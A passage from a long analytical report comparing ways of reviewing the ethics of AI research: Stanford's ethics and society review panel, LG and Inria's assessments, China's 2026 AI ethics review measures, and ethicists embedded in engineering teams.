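| Dual use (someone turning well-meant work to harmful ends) | 10 | 8 |
| Harms to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harms to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Faulty tools or mistakes by users | 2 | 4 |

Researchers were better at noticing gaps in their data, a familiar problem in machine learning, than at noticing who might suffer if the project succeeded. Panellists mentioned harms to particular groups more often than any other theme, and this was the only common theme they raised more often than the researchers did.

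The panel raised new risks on 26 of the 35 projects, including eight of the ten whose teams had to respond (80%) and 18 of the 25 whose teams did not (72%). These rates are close, so the panel probably demanded replies because the risks were severe or the plans were weak, and evidently not because a team had missed something. Eighteen teams learned of a risk they had not mentioned and were free to do nothing about it. Asking each of them for a two-sentence answer would have taken little time.

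The panel was better at finding problems than solutions. Panellists proposed specific mitigations for only six projects, pointed to earlier work for four and suggested a collaborator for two.

### What the researchers thought

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects (66%) answered a survey, and 58% of those who replied said that the review had influenced the design of their project. According to the chart that Bernstein and colleagues published, that is 15 of 26 answers, and five of the 15 people only "somewhat" agreed. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. Of the six respondents who had been through at least one round of replies, four (67%) said that the review had influenced their design.

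All 26 respondents said they would submit another project to the review, although Michael Bernstein, the computer scientist who co-founded it, had expected complaints about red tape. About eight of them would do so only if they had to. Because the review was a condition of HAI funding, their willingness to return is weak evidence that they valued it. Everyone who had gone through a round of replies said they would do it voluntarily.

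Follow-up interviews with 16 researchers are more informative because the interviewers asked what concrete changes the review had led to. Four could name one, and two of them described significant changes, including a new main research question. Six others expected the review to shape work still at an early stage. Five thought it had changed nothing. The last said the review could have made a difference, but even at the funding stage it came too late, because the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected.

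The figure therefore falls from 58% to 25% if we count only changes that someone could describe. Neither number measures the review's effect very well. Researchers were judging their own conduct, and there was no record of their attitudes or plans from before the review to compare the answers with. Some had even chosen this grant programme because it included an ethics review. Those who did not answer might also have been less impressed. One answer from each of the 12 missing projects would have lowered the 58% to 39% if all were negative, or raised it to 71% if all were positive. As a precaution, the organisers brought in interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme, and one organiser, a dean who supervised some of the researchers, did not analyse the data.

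Of the 26 respondents, 20 agreed that the panel should have the power to reject proposals, and only one disagreed. Opinions in the interviews were more mixed, and engineers were the most hesitant. Researchers may also value the protection of a review, as 73% thought it had made public criticism of their project less likely.

### What went wrong

Many researchers confused the review with an IRB. Fourteen of the 35 statements covered matters such as participants' consent, and panellists also asked about them. David Magnus, a bioethicist and one of the founders, gives an example in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. A team developing wearable robots had considered every relevant risk to the people who would test them but overlooked privacy problems that would arise only when people wore the robots in daily life.

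The organisers now tell applicants to leave out anything that directly affects participants, and give them paired examples showing what belongs to each body. This should help, but panellists need the same instruction. One engineer who went through several exchanges felt that the final questions would never change the research and that the panel just wanted a reply on file.

Panellists also tended to act as judges when the organisers wanted coaches, which isn't surprising, since professors spend much of their time assessing papers and grant proposals. One researcher complained that the comments pointed out details missing from the statement, as a paper review would, when the team had hoped for perspectives it hadn't considered. Another received a list of "have you thought of" questions. The team had already considered most of them, and the researcher couldn't tell how serious the panel thought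 any of them were.

The panel had this information in its private scores. It may be right to keep the scores from researchers, who might argue about them and ignore the comments. But the chairs could tell each team which concern matters most and what would resolve it. They could also start with a short conversation instead of a written request, an option that Bernstein and colleagues consider.

Good coaching also requires reviewers to accept correction. The panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. A researcher on the team explained that living near an ice sheet did not mean those communities would see a greater effect on their sea level, and the panel dropped the question. The researcher later praised the panellists for responding like people and not insisting that the team fill in every box.

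The panellists disagreed about whether a badly designed study is also an ethical problem. Sociologists tended to think so, because wrong conclusions can mislead governments and damage trust in the field. The objection is that an ethics panel will repeat the merit review, probably with less expertise. A workable rule might be for the panel to raise a flaw in the method only when it can name someone a wrong result would harm. That would cover a biased sample in a study meant to guide school admissions, but not an inelegant statistical model. In practice, panellists raised questions of method and merit on only two of the 35 seed projects.

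Researchers most consistently asked for more help with the statement. One engineer found it very difficult to "poke holes in your own story" and wanted specific questions, such as whether the system discriminates on a protected characteristic. The organisers responded with a list of common risks, each with a sample principle and mitigation, though applicants may just copy the examples. The organisers suspected that many of the people asking for more guidance had not read what was already available.

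### From 41 proposals to 160

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million in research funds. Stanford HAI (2024) gave these totals in a letter to the National Science Foundation, the American research funder, which had asked for advice on research ethics. The most common risk it reported was bias, which came up in 80% of projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Erosion of privacy came up in 45%, errors by the AI tool in 34%, the exclusion of affected communities in 26% and mistakes by users in 23%.

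These seven figures add up to an average of 3.3 kinds of risk per project, so a statement that mentions only one is probably incomplete. The figures count the risks that researchers and panellists wrote about, not harms that occurred. The instructions included a list of common risks, which may have led people to mention some of them more often.

The most encouraging case in the letter is a project to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. The researchers realised from an example in the instructions that someone could use their algorithm to design poisons, before any panellist had read the proposal. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to do more, because the tool would attract malicious users. The team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily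 returned to the panel for advice. This prompted the panel's organisers to develop a framework for reducing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, reported that the panel had received occasional requests to review projects outside the grant programme, and that students in a course on designing AI took part in a mock review.

Stanford still runs the process. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* and *2026 Seed Grants* both required the one-page statement. The second call closed on 18 August 2026, and HAI expects to award about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and notify the winners in November. It lists the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria.

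The process is weakest after the money is released. Bernstein and colleagues wanted researchers to give a short update on their statement in their annual reports to the funder. In the 2026 call, HAI asks for a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not mention the commitments made to the panel. Commitments like the stress-sensing team's promise about its papers may be forgotten two years later. Adding a question to the final report form about what the team did to meet each commitment would largely fix this.

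### LG AI Research and Inria

The South Korean electronics group LG has ethics bodies both at group level and in its laboratory, LG AI Research, according to the laboratory's *Responsible AI*. Since 2024, the laboratory has carried out an "ethical impact assessment" of every research project, covering the project's whole life. LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust* reports 219 potential risks in about 60 projects for 2025. The previous figures were similar, at 229 risks in 70 projects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'*.

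IEEE's summary, *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities*, adds that the laboratory closed about 82% of the 219 risks, or about 180, and linked the remaining 40 or so to future projects. Stanford's published figures cover the risks that people raised and the projects that passed, so we can't calculate an equivalent number from them.

A forum should copy this record of open and closed risks, but take care over what "closed" means. A team might close a risk by changing the design, by testing and finding no problem, or by deciding that the risk is acceptable. Only the first is a mitigation. A project team that decides for itself when a risk is closed has an incentive to close it early. It would be safer for the reviewer who raised the risk to approve its closure, and for the forum to report the three kinds of closure separately.

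LG also has an advantage over universities because it employs the researchers and can require an assessment of every project. Stanford's panel depends on researchers wanting a particular grant, so a professor who dislikes the review can look for money elsewhere.

Inria, the French national institute for computer science research, has a committee for assessing legal and ethical risks, known by its French initials as COERLE. A combined committee could avoid some of the confusion at Stanford, because a researcher whose sensor raises concerns would not have to work out which body handles which kind of risk. But legal questions often have deadlines and definite answers, so they may take up most of the meeting. The committee could guard against this by discussing societal risk first.

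### Readers' time and triage

Stanford's figures allow a rough estimate of the workload. Each of the 41 proposals had two readers, which makes 82 readings. The panel seems to have had 15 members, so each would have read five or six proposals. There were also at least 19 rounds of replies, one for each of the 16 teams that had to respond and at least one more for each of the three that went further. The hours in this table are assumptions, because the organisers have not published any.

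| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and commenting | 82 readings, 1.5 hours each | 123 |
| Panel meeting | 15 people for 2 hours | 30 |
| Readers checking replies | 19 rounds, two readers, half an hour each | 19 |
| Chairs handling replies | 19 rounds, 1.5 hours each | 29 |
| Total | | about 200 |

This comes to about five hours per proposal, or between 11 and 12 hours a year for each panellist, not counting the chairs' work. If we also assume a rate of $150 an hour, a review would cost about $750, or 1% of a $75,000 grant. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, and it is harder to find enough of the right people with time to spare.

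Applicants may well spend more time than the panel does. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology. If four teams applied for each of 41 grants and every team spent four hours on its statement, applicants would spend 656 hours, more than three times the panel's total, and most of that time would go into projects that never get funded. A funder could ask only the finalists for a statement, but then most teams would plan their projects without thinking about the risks. Keeping the statement to one page seems a fair compromise. None of the researchers interviewed at Stanford wanted it shorter, though nearly all said they had no time for a more demanding process.

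The panel's workload becomes a serious problem as the number of proposals grows. At two readings per proposal, 400 proposals would require 800 readings, or about 53 for each of 15 panellists. Bernstein and colleagues suggest triage, in which staff, postdoctoral researchers or graduate students would make a first selection. They estimate that this could halve the number of proposals that professors read, because many projects carry no substantial risk. Each panellist would still have about 27 readings. To keep the load per panellist at its first-year level, Stanford would need about 73 panellists with triage or 146 without it.

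Stanford has since used some staff as reviewers. Its 2021–22 panel had two staff members and seven professors, not counting the four chairs. In its letter, HAI also suggested that the National Science Foundation add one or two people with relevant expertise to its existing merit reviews, which might take less time than setting up a separate process. These reviewers would hear the scientific discussion and could ask questions immediately. They might also be outnumbered, as the outsiders on IRBs often are.

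Horizon 2020, a European research funding programme, used triage on a larger scale. Buljan and colleagues explain that European Research Council staff generally looked first at proposals that raised no immediate ethics issue and decided whether they needed a full screening. At least two outside experts carried out each screening, and serious or complex cases could go on to a deeper assessment. Another part of the programme, which funds researchers' training and mobility, sent most of its successful proposals straight to the experts. Project teams did not do the sorting in either part.

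Stanford's own results are a reason to be careful with triage. The panel raised new risks on 72% of the seed projects it passed without requiring a reply, and triage would tend to remove these projects before they reached the panel. If it removed 20 of the 41 proposals and the rate were the same, about 14 teams would no longer hear about a new risk from the panel. Some of those risks were probably minor, and staff could point out others, since the organisers' plan allows for written comments from staff and a conversation with a professor on request. But the people doing triage need enough training to recognise a risk that the applicants have left out, because a statement with nothing alarming in it may come from a safe project or from a team that hasn't thought hard about the risks.

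The forum can check whether the selection works by choosing 20 cleared proposals at random each year and giving them a full review, without telling the readers which ones they are. If one in ten cleared proposals should have gone to the panel, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. Under the same assumptions as before, this would take about 60 hours of reading. If the review finds a serious case, the forum should look again at similar proposals it cleared that year, preferably before their funds go out.

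## Meeting a legal duty to have a committee under China's 2026 rules

China requires ethics review of risky AI work regardless of who funds the work, whereas Stanford's review depends on a grant. On 20 March 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government bodies adopted trial measures on ethics review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. The measures took effect on the day of issue, so they had apparently been in force for two weeks when Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) announced them on 3 April.

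These AI measures rely on general measures from 2023 for the size of the committee, its voting rule and the list of violations. The general measures cover all of science, including animal experiments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English version, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

### Who needs a committee

The AI measures bind universities, research institutes, hospitals, companies and other organisations that do AI research or development in mainland China. A project needs review if it may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, even if it has no human participants. The people doing the work must first assess their own project and apply for review if it is within the scope. Their committee writes the method for that assessment and helps them with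 it.

It is less clear whether every such organisation must have its own committee. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with a full English translation, says that all must. But Article 9 of the AI measures ties the duty to Article 4 of the general measures, which requires a committee only if an organisation's research involves ethically "sensitive" areas and lets others set one up if they need it. The general measures do not define "sensitive", so a company that builds, say, software for screening job applicants would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

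The draft of August 2025, available as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required only organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to have a committee. A company could have argued that it was exempt because it lacked the staff or money. The final wording is better because the duty depends on the research rather than the organisation's resources.

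An organisation with no committee, or an inadequate one, must send its projects to an ethics service centre for review. A researcher with no employer must use a centre too. Provincial authorities and national ministries can set up these centres within existing institutions, and the centres also offer training and advice. A small company outside the sensitive areas can therefore rely on a centre permanently. A large laboratory working in those areas could probably get a valid review from a centre, but the law would still require it to have its own committee.

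### The missing sociologist

The general measures require at least seven members, five of whom must attend a meeting. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* incorrectly gives five as the usual minimum membership. The members must include men and women, and some people from other organisations. They serve terms of up to five years and can be re-elected, with no stated limit on the number of terms.

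The disciplines changed as the rules developed. The first version in this table comes from AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023).

| Text | Backgrounds named |
|---|---|
| General measures, draft of April 2023 | Relevant science and technology, ethics, law, sociology |
| General measures, adopted in September 2023 | Relevant science and technology, ethics, law |
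| AI measures, March 2026 | AI technology, AI applications, ethics, law |

Sociology also disappeared from the rule on the outside experts who re-examine the riskiest projects. The reason is unclear, but it may be that many technical institutes would have struggled to find a sociologist. Specialists in AI applications may fill part of the gap, since someone who has installed software in twenty hospitals knows a lot about how nurses use it. But these specialists are likely to come from the industry, and may be less inclined than a sociologist to ask who is worse off even when the software works.

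The lists are open-ended, so an organisation can still appoint a sociologist. Four people are enough to cover the four backgrounds in the AI measures, which leaves three of the seven seats free. But the measures set no proportions, so a committee of five engineers, one ethicist and one lawyer would seem to comply.

A smaller change concerns ethnic minority areas. Under the 2023 draft, organisations there had to consider including members of minority groups. The adopted text instead requires members who are "familiar with local conditions". This duty is firmer, but an official from the majority population could meet it.

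### From application to decision

The project leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan must cover the algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended products and their expected users. The risk assessment must come with arrangements for monitoring risks and responding to emergencies.

The 2025 draft also required applicants to assess risks from "misuse, and abuse" of the technology, but the final text mentions only its expected application. This is a step backwards, because an honest team can describe a tool's expected use accurately and still overlook dual use, as Stanford's toxicity researchers did until they were asked about it. A Chinese committee can still ask about misuse, ideally on its own form.

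The committee then considers six subjects:

- Human well-being: whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: whether the team chose its training data sensibly and has taken steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation".
- Control: whether the system copes with unusual conditions, and whether users can intervene in its operation.
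- Transparency: whether the team discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks.
- Accountability: whether logs allow someone to trace what happened at each stage.
- Privacy: whether the team protects private data throughout.

In the draft, well-being came last, in the same item as staff qualifications, and privacy had no heading of its own.

At least five members must attend, including people from the different backgrounds. Outside specialists can advise but not vote. The AI measures contain no voting rule, so the general measures apply, and they require a two-thirds vote of the members present for any decision. If five members attend, approval takes four votes, so the ethicist and the lawyer can block it together. If all seven attend, approval takes five votes, and the other members can outvote those two. A chair who wants a project to pass therefore has a reason to get all seven members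 to attend. A refusal also needs two-thirds, so a divided meeting may end without a decision.

The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the application, or longer in complex cases. It can approve the project, refuse it, or require changes and then review it again. The second review is in the Chinese text, reprinted in full by 清风物语 (2026), a newsletter from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geopolitechs translates this last option as "approval after modification", which would let a team make the changes and start work. The general measures allow a committee to approve a project with modifications, and the list of decisions in the AI measures is open-ended, so committees may continue to use both options.

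An applicant who disagrees with a decision has three working days to appeal, which is very little time to answer a technical objection. The appeal goes to the body that made the decision, which has seven working days to decide again if it finds the grounds sufficient. Neither set of measures provides for an appeal to anyone else.

A simplified procedure is also available for projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, for small changes to approved projects, and for routine follow-up. The chair picks two or more members to do the review. If they disagree, have doubts or reach a negative opinion, the project goes to a full meeting. This is a sensible safeguard, but the chair can still choose two engineers, who may have no doubts because they overlook the same problems.

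### Re-examination by outside experts

Three kinds of development need a second review after the committee has passed them:

- systems that integrate people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions, life or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

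The general measures already included these items in a list of seven, along with research on human embryos and brain implants. 周, 孙 and 周 (2024) single out this second review in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* as a new model for dealing with larger ethical risks.

If a city hospital develops software that decides, without a doctor, which emergency patients to treat first, the software would almost certainly fall under the third item. The hospital's committee has 30 days to reach a preliminary opinion. The hospital then applies to the provincial authority, which convenes experts in the field and in areas such as ethics and law. (State companies under the central government, and institutions directly under central bodies, apply to a ministry instead.) The panel cannot include anyone from the hospital's committee and must decide by a two-thirds majority of all its members. The hospital should hear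 the result within 30 days of applying. The two reviews take up to about two months if nobody asks for changes.

Formally, the hospital's committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. In practice, the experts seem to have a veto, because the general measures make it a violation to carry out a listed project that has not passed re-examination.

The panel reviews only projects that a committee has already approved, so it can correct a lenient committee but not an overcautious one. It may also review fewer projects than the list suggests. A project can skip re-examination if it already needs registration, filing or official approval under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and if that process covers ethics. Many systems capable of influencing public opinion presumably fall under those rules. The officials who handle the filings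 may check them carefully, but the AI measures do not require any of them to be an ethicist.

The authorities can delegate re-examination to a service centre. Unlike the draft, the final text forbids a centre from both reviewing and re-examining the same project. It does not forbid a centre from advising a company on its application and then reviewing that application, so a careful company would buy its advice from someone else.

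### Follow-up, emergencies and changes from the draft

The time limits in the 2025 draft survived unchanged.

| Provision | Draft, August 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up of approved projects | At most 12 months apart | Same |
| Follow-up of projects on the list | At most 6 months apart | Same |
| Emergency review | Within 72 hours | Same |
| First stage of an emergency review, for projects on the list | Within 36 hours | Same |
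| Duty to have a committee | Organisations with the "necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that Article 4 of the general measures covers |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Service centres | May review and re-examine the same project | May not do both |

All four time limits apply "generally", so a committee can exceed them with good reason. Between follow-ups, the project leader must report any change in the risks. The committee can suspend or end a project at any stage, which makes approval less final than at Stanford.

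The emergency procedure is for events such as an epidemic, when a hospital might need new diagnostic software within days. Under the general measures, the 72 hours include the experts' work, so the experts would have about 36 hours left after the committee finishes. The general measures also forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

### What a legal duty adds

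The main advantage of the Chinese rules is that they close two gaps in the American rules for IRBs by covering companies that fund their own research and by including social effects among the review criteria. "Algorithmic exploitation", for example, concerns people such as delivery riders, whose working conditions depend on software. A committee can ask about it even if no riders take part in the study. Geopolitechs connects it with rules that require human override of the algorithms on delivery and ride-hailing platforms.

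The European Union's ethics appraisal, as in Horizon 2020, applies only to teams seeking EU research funding, so a company can avoid it by paying for its own research. But the EU brings in experts from outside the applicant's organisation, whereas most Chinese projects need only the approval of a committee that the applicant's employer has set up.

The rules also require organisations to give the committee staff, an office and money, and to take steps to protect its independence. A manager who thinks ethics review is a waste of time can't leave it out of the budget. When a committee refuses a project, management cannot lawfully go ahead with it, whereas OpenAI could with adult mode.

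The severity of the consequences is less clear. SESEC notes that the AI measures contain no penalties of their own and rely on other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The general measures list the violations, such as starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, forging documents and obstructing a review. Members can also face penalties for favouritism, abuse of power or neglect of duty, and anyone invited to join a committee should know this before accepting. The risk of penalties may discourage members from approving a friend's project without reading it, but it could also make them reject a useful project.

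### What it risks

An organisation must register the committee's members and charter on a national platform within 30 days and submit a report by 31 March each year. It can meet both requirements without taking the rules seriously, for example by having a committee that approves everything after ten minutes.

Experience in medicine, where ethics committees are older, suggests this is a real danger. In *AI与伦理*, 张 (2026) interviewed Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University, who said that committees' competence varies widely and that researchers must follow the approved plan in substance, not just in form. He also warned that recognising another institution's review does not mean skipping review. The AI measures allow organisations working on the same project to recognise each other's results. This avoids duplicate work, but partners could send the project to the most lenient committee.

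Dependence on the employer is a more basic problem. The organisation that wants the project also sets up the committee and pays for it. Some members must come from outside, but the rules don't specify how many, who chooses the members, or on what grounds the organisation can remove them. An engineer who votes against a product may be opposing the department head who decides on promotions.

Committees can do something about this themselves, because the general measures let them write their own charters. A charter could limit the grounds for dismissal, reserve the chair for an outsider and require a non-technical reviewer in every simplified review. Management might resist these rules, but it would then have to explain how else it meets its duty to protect the committee's independence.

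The criteria also serve the aims of the state. Public order is one of the reasons for review, and one stated purpose of the AI measures is the healthy development of the AI industry. Experts who re-examine a project must consider "the actual situation of China's S&T development", which could favour approving a risky system that the government considers important. According to CSET, the 2025 draft required organisations to confirm that their technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

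The item on public opinion requires a second review of systems that can manipulate millions of voters or spread panic, which an ethicist might welcome. But it also covers an app that helps workers organise a strike, and in that case the review may protect the authorities from the public. An ethicist on the committee could consider the app harmless, or even valuable, and still have to pass it to a panel that the government has convened. Most of the criteria, such as discrimination, privacy and users' control, would be familiar to a committee in any country, but the political ones are likely to matter most for the projects on the list.

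### Practice since April 2026

The government is still testing the system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that on 9 May the ministry announced a pilot in provinces and cities that have national zones for AI innovation. It mentions discrimination by algorithms and emotional dependence as growing risks. The pilot's tasks include helping organisations form committees, setting up service centres and turning experience from reviews into technical standards.

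According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the pilot runs from 1 June to 30 November 2026, with one or two cities from each participating province. The provinces had until 20 May, 11 days after the announcement, to submit their plans. Provincial authorities must carry out at least three expert re-examinations during the six months, and the results will help the ministry revise the list. The pilot should also produce more than five standards and a database of cases. This would help new committees decide how strict to be, since they have little other guidance.

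The ministry monitors progress every month, and the regions that do best will receive publicity, favourable policies and money. This gives cities a reason to carry out reviews, but also to report that the reviews went well. A city that found its committees were approving everything without discussion would have little to gain by reporting it.

At a press conference on 26 August, the ministry said it was organising reviews and related services in several cities (姜, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, Beijing News). The article does not give the number of projects that committees had reviewed, changed or refused. The cities must submit summary reports once the pilot ends.

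## Placing ethicists and social scientists inside engineering teams

Under the Chinese rules, a committee reviews a project's plan before work starts and may not look at it again for a year. In the meantime, the engineers choose data, drop features and set defaults, usually with no outsider present to question their decisions. Embedded ethicists or social scientists work alongside the engineers and can question these decisions as they are made. This is one response to the Collingridge dilemma, because people then know more about the technology than they did at the proposal stage and can still change it. But embedded specialists normally have no vote or veto and have to rely on persuasion.

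### Twelve weeks in a laboratory

The best-documented method is socio-technical integration research (STIR), which Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed over three years in an engineering laboratory. *What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) describes its use at Delft University of Technology and Arizona State. At each university, Schuurbiers followed two doctoral students in molecular biology for 12 weeks, spending 8–12 hours a week in the laboratory and joining its meetings when he could. He interviewed them at the start and end about their aims, how they made decisions, and how they saw the ethical and social side of their work. For comparison, four other students had only the two interviews.

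During the 12 weeks, Schuurbiers and each student regularly went through a decision using a four-part protocol: the decision itself (the "opportunity"), the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the possible outcomes. He also drew diagrams showing how the decisions led to one another, and the students corrected the diagrams.

Some of the questions can sound trivial, such as whether a student would repeat a gel run, a routine test that separates molecules by size. This might first bring up time and money, then what the supervisor expects, and then whether other scientists could verify the result. Schuurbiers also raised broader topics. He discussed workers' health and the social value of research with all four students, but the dual use of synthetic biology with only two. The topics depended on the project and the experiments under way at the time, so a serious risk could easily go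 unmentioned.

Schuurbiers deliberately raised ethical issues. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, used a stricter approach, in which the embedded researcher asks questions but tries not to introduce values, preferences or suggestions. Scientists may well talk more freely to someone who isn't telling them what to think. But if the researcher sees a danger that they never mention, she can only ask questions and hope they notice it too, whereas Stanford's panel could name a risk outright. A company that embeds someone for safety should let that person give plain warnings.

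### A decision about nanomaterial waste

*STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2011) reports on a programme in which ten doctoral students worked in 20 laboratories, two each, across ten countries. Other researchers carried out similar studies alongside them. One of these researchers, Bastien Miorin, a master's student in political science, talked to a researcher in an American laboratory about how the group threw away its nanomaterials. The case fits the protocol as follows, although the considerations are partly reconstructed.

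| Part of the protocol | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A decision the researcher has to make soon | How to dispose of leftover nanomaterials |
| Considerations | What bears on the decision | Possible harm outside the laboratory, how to classify the waste, time |
| Alternatives | Different ways to deal with it | Municipal waste or hazardous waste |
| Outcomes | The likely choice and its consequences | Safer disposal, perhaps, but slower research |

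The researcher stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a laboratory meeting to decide whether to treat them as hazardous. Neither he nor the group could settle the question. He said the discussion might have been a "waste of time", since it had slowed his research without a clear benefit. But he and Miorin were later writing an opinion piece together, in which they argued that such discussions can reveal policy problems that people outside a laboratory cannot see.

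Someone changed a habit that he would probably never have described in a grant proposal, but the conversation didn't produce an answer. A safety officer or a lawyer might have found one in an afternoon, and a committee could have turned it into a rule for every laboratory in the university, so an embedded ethicist needs somewhere to send questions that a team can't resolve.

### Which changes last

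Many scientists at first denied that they had anything to discuss. A laboratory director told Shannon Conley, one of the ten students, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, one of the people she worked with exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" Fisher and Guston say that this shift was common but tended to take several weeks, which is a reason to doubt that a single committee meeting would produce it.

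Some of the changes were small. After Schuurbiers asked critical questions about safety in a presentation, several people started wearing their lab coats again. Conley's first laboratory started a newsletter for patients. A researcher in another laboratory was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He had found none after the wet cycle, so he switched to the dry cycle, a possibility that had come up in an earlier session with the protocol, and got much more revealing results. The switch improved the science and was also relevant to people who would eat from the plates.

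A year and a half after Schuurbiers left, the director of his second laboratory said that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought changes lasted only if they were connected to what motivated the student's own research. If that is generally true, embedding would work best when the ethical choice also helps the project, and would be less reliable when the two conflict, such as when the safer product is less profitable.

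Fisher and Guston's evidence comes from an annual report to their funder, and the embedded researchers themselves documented the changes. The laboratories had also agreed to host the researchers. Most of the examples come from biology and nanotechnology, so it is uncertain how well they apply to an AI company, where a team may change its design every week.

The 2026 study has similar weaknesses. It began with five early-career researchers on a large COVID-19 project in Germany, one of whom dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. The others worked in virology, physics and engineering and had 12 weekly sessions each, some online. Yaddanapudi and colleagues trace one person's change of mind in detail. In week 1, this researcher thought talking to the public would take time away from the laboratory, but in week 2 said such conversations could help people trust the results. By week 12,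 after an encouraging response from the public, the researcher planned to present the work at the institute's open science day.

The plan may be a good one, but it was still only a plan, and the public's encouragement could explain it as well as the sessions could. Two other participants went further. One looked for ways to make a product cheaper, and the other began to redistribute project money within the research group. Everyone in the study had the sessions, so there was no comparison group. The team that ran the sessions also judged the results, partly by asking the same questions before and after. After 12 weeks of conversation, participants may have had a good idea of which answers the questioner wanted.

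### Ethicists and rapporteurs in research projects

*Embedded ethics* (2022), by McLennan and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, proposed a more direct role for ethicists in medical AI. The ethicist and the technical team exchange views regularly, formally or informally, throughout development. Together they try to anticipate, identify and address ethical issues, and they return to these issues as the work goes on. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (2024), a guide to the approach in healthcare AI, recommends that embedded researchers attend regular team meetings and work in the same place as the team when possible. The researchers go back and forth between the ethical literature and the engineers' specific problem.

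Suppose a team is building software that decides which X-rays a radiologist should read first. When the engineers choose how many false alarms to accept, an ethicist at the meeting can ask which patients will wait longer as a result. Two months later, a doctor mentions that night staff have started to ignore the software's warnings, and the team has to reconsider its choice. A committee that approved the original choice might never hear that the night staff were ignoring the warnings.

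The 2022 paper makes a proposal but does not test it. The 2024 guide describes embedding as particularly productive in making teams sensitive to new concerns and keeping ethics from becoming an afterthought. This is encouraging, but it is the judgement of people who favour the method and are likely to recall the meetings in which they were useful more readily than others.

In the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, members of the scientific subprojects served as ethics rapporteurs, taking ethical concerns to the programme's ethics staff and bringing advice back. A rapporteur already understands the science and knows whom to ask, and the arrangement needs few new staff. But rapporteurs have their own research to do and may share their colleagues' blind spots, so they are probably more useful as a link to an ethicist than as a replacement for one.

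Embedded ethicists also need funding. O'Shaughnessy, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroethics guidance documents*, reviewed 15 sets of guidance on technologies that measure or alter the brain. The guidance often calls on funding agencies to support ethicists in technical research teams. An ethicist paid by the funder also has less reason to please the head of the laboratory. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues add that many companies may pay for legal and compliance staff but have nobody who works on ethics.

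### Philosophers employed by AI companies

Large technology companies hire ethics experts into their AI engineering teams, and *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2023) describes the practice as increasingly common. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2019 paper on why AI safety needs social scientists, went on to work at Anthropic on the character of its models.

A philosopher on an engineering team can have more influence than any reviewer, because she helps decide how a model should behave before there is anything to review. But this also makes her one of the model's designers, with as much reason as an engineer to believe the design is good. She may be less likely than others to notice flaws in a principle she wrote. A forum that examines the model should question her as a member of the team and find its independent ethicist elsewhere.

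### Moral imagination workshops at Google

Google has tried workshops, which are less demanding than adding a permanent ethicist or social scientist to a team. Between 2019 and 2025, a group of its staff ran more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops for product and research teams, with about 1,000 participants, according to *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026). Each workshop lasts one or two days. Participation is voluntary, and a member of the team usually requests the workshop.

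The facilitators first talk to that person about the project and write a story about its technology. In *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023) explain that the story is set five or ten years ahead and ends on a cliffhanger. Participants play users, regulators, affected communities or people who want to misuse the technology, and argue from those positions. They then discuss which values are at stake and what they are responsible for. Finally, they write "responsibility objectives", such as a design change or a question to investigate, and add them to the documents the team already uses to plan its work.

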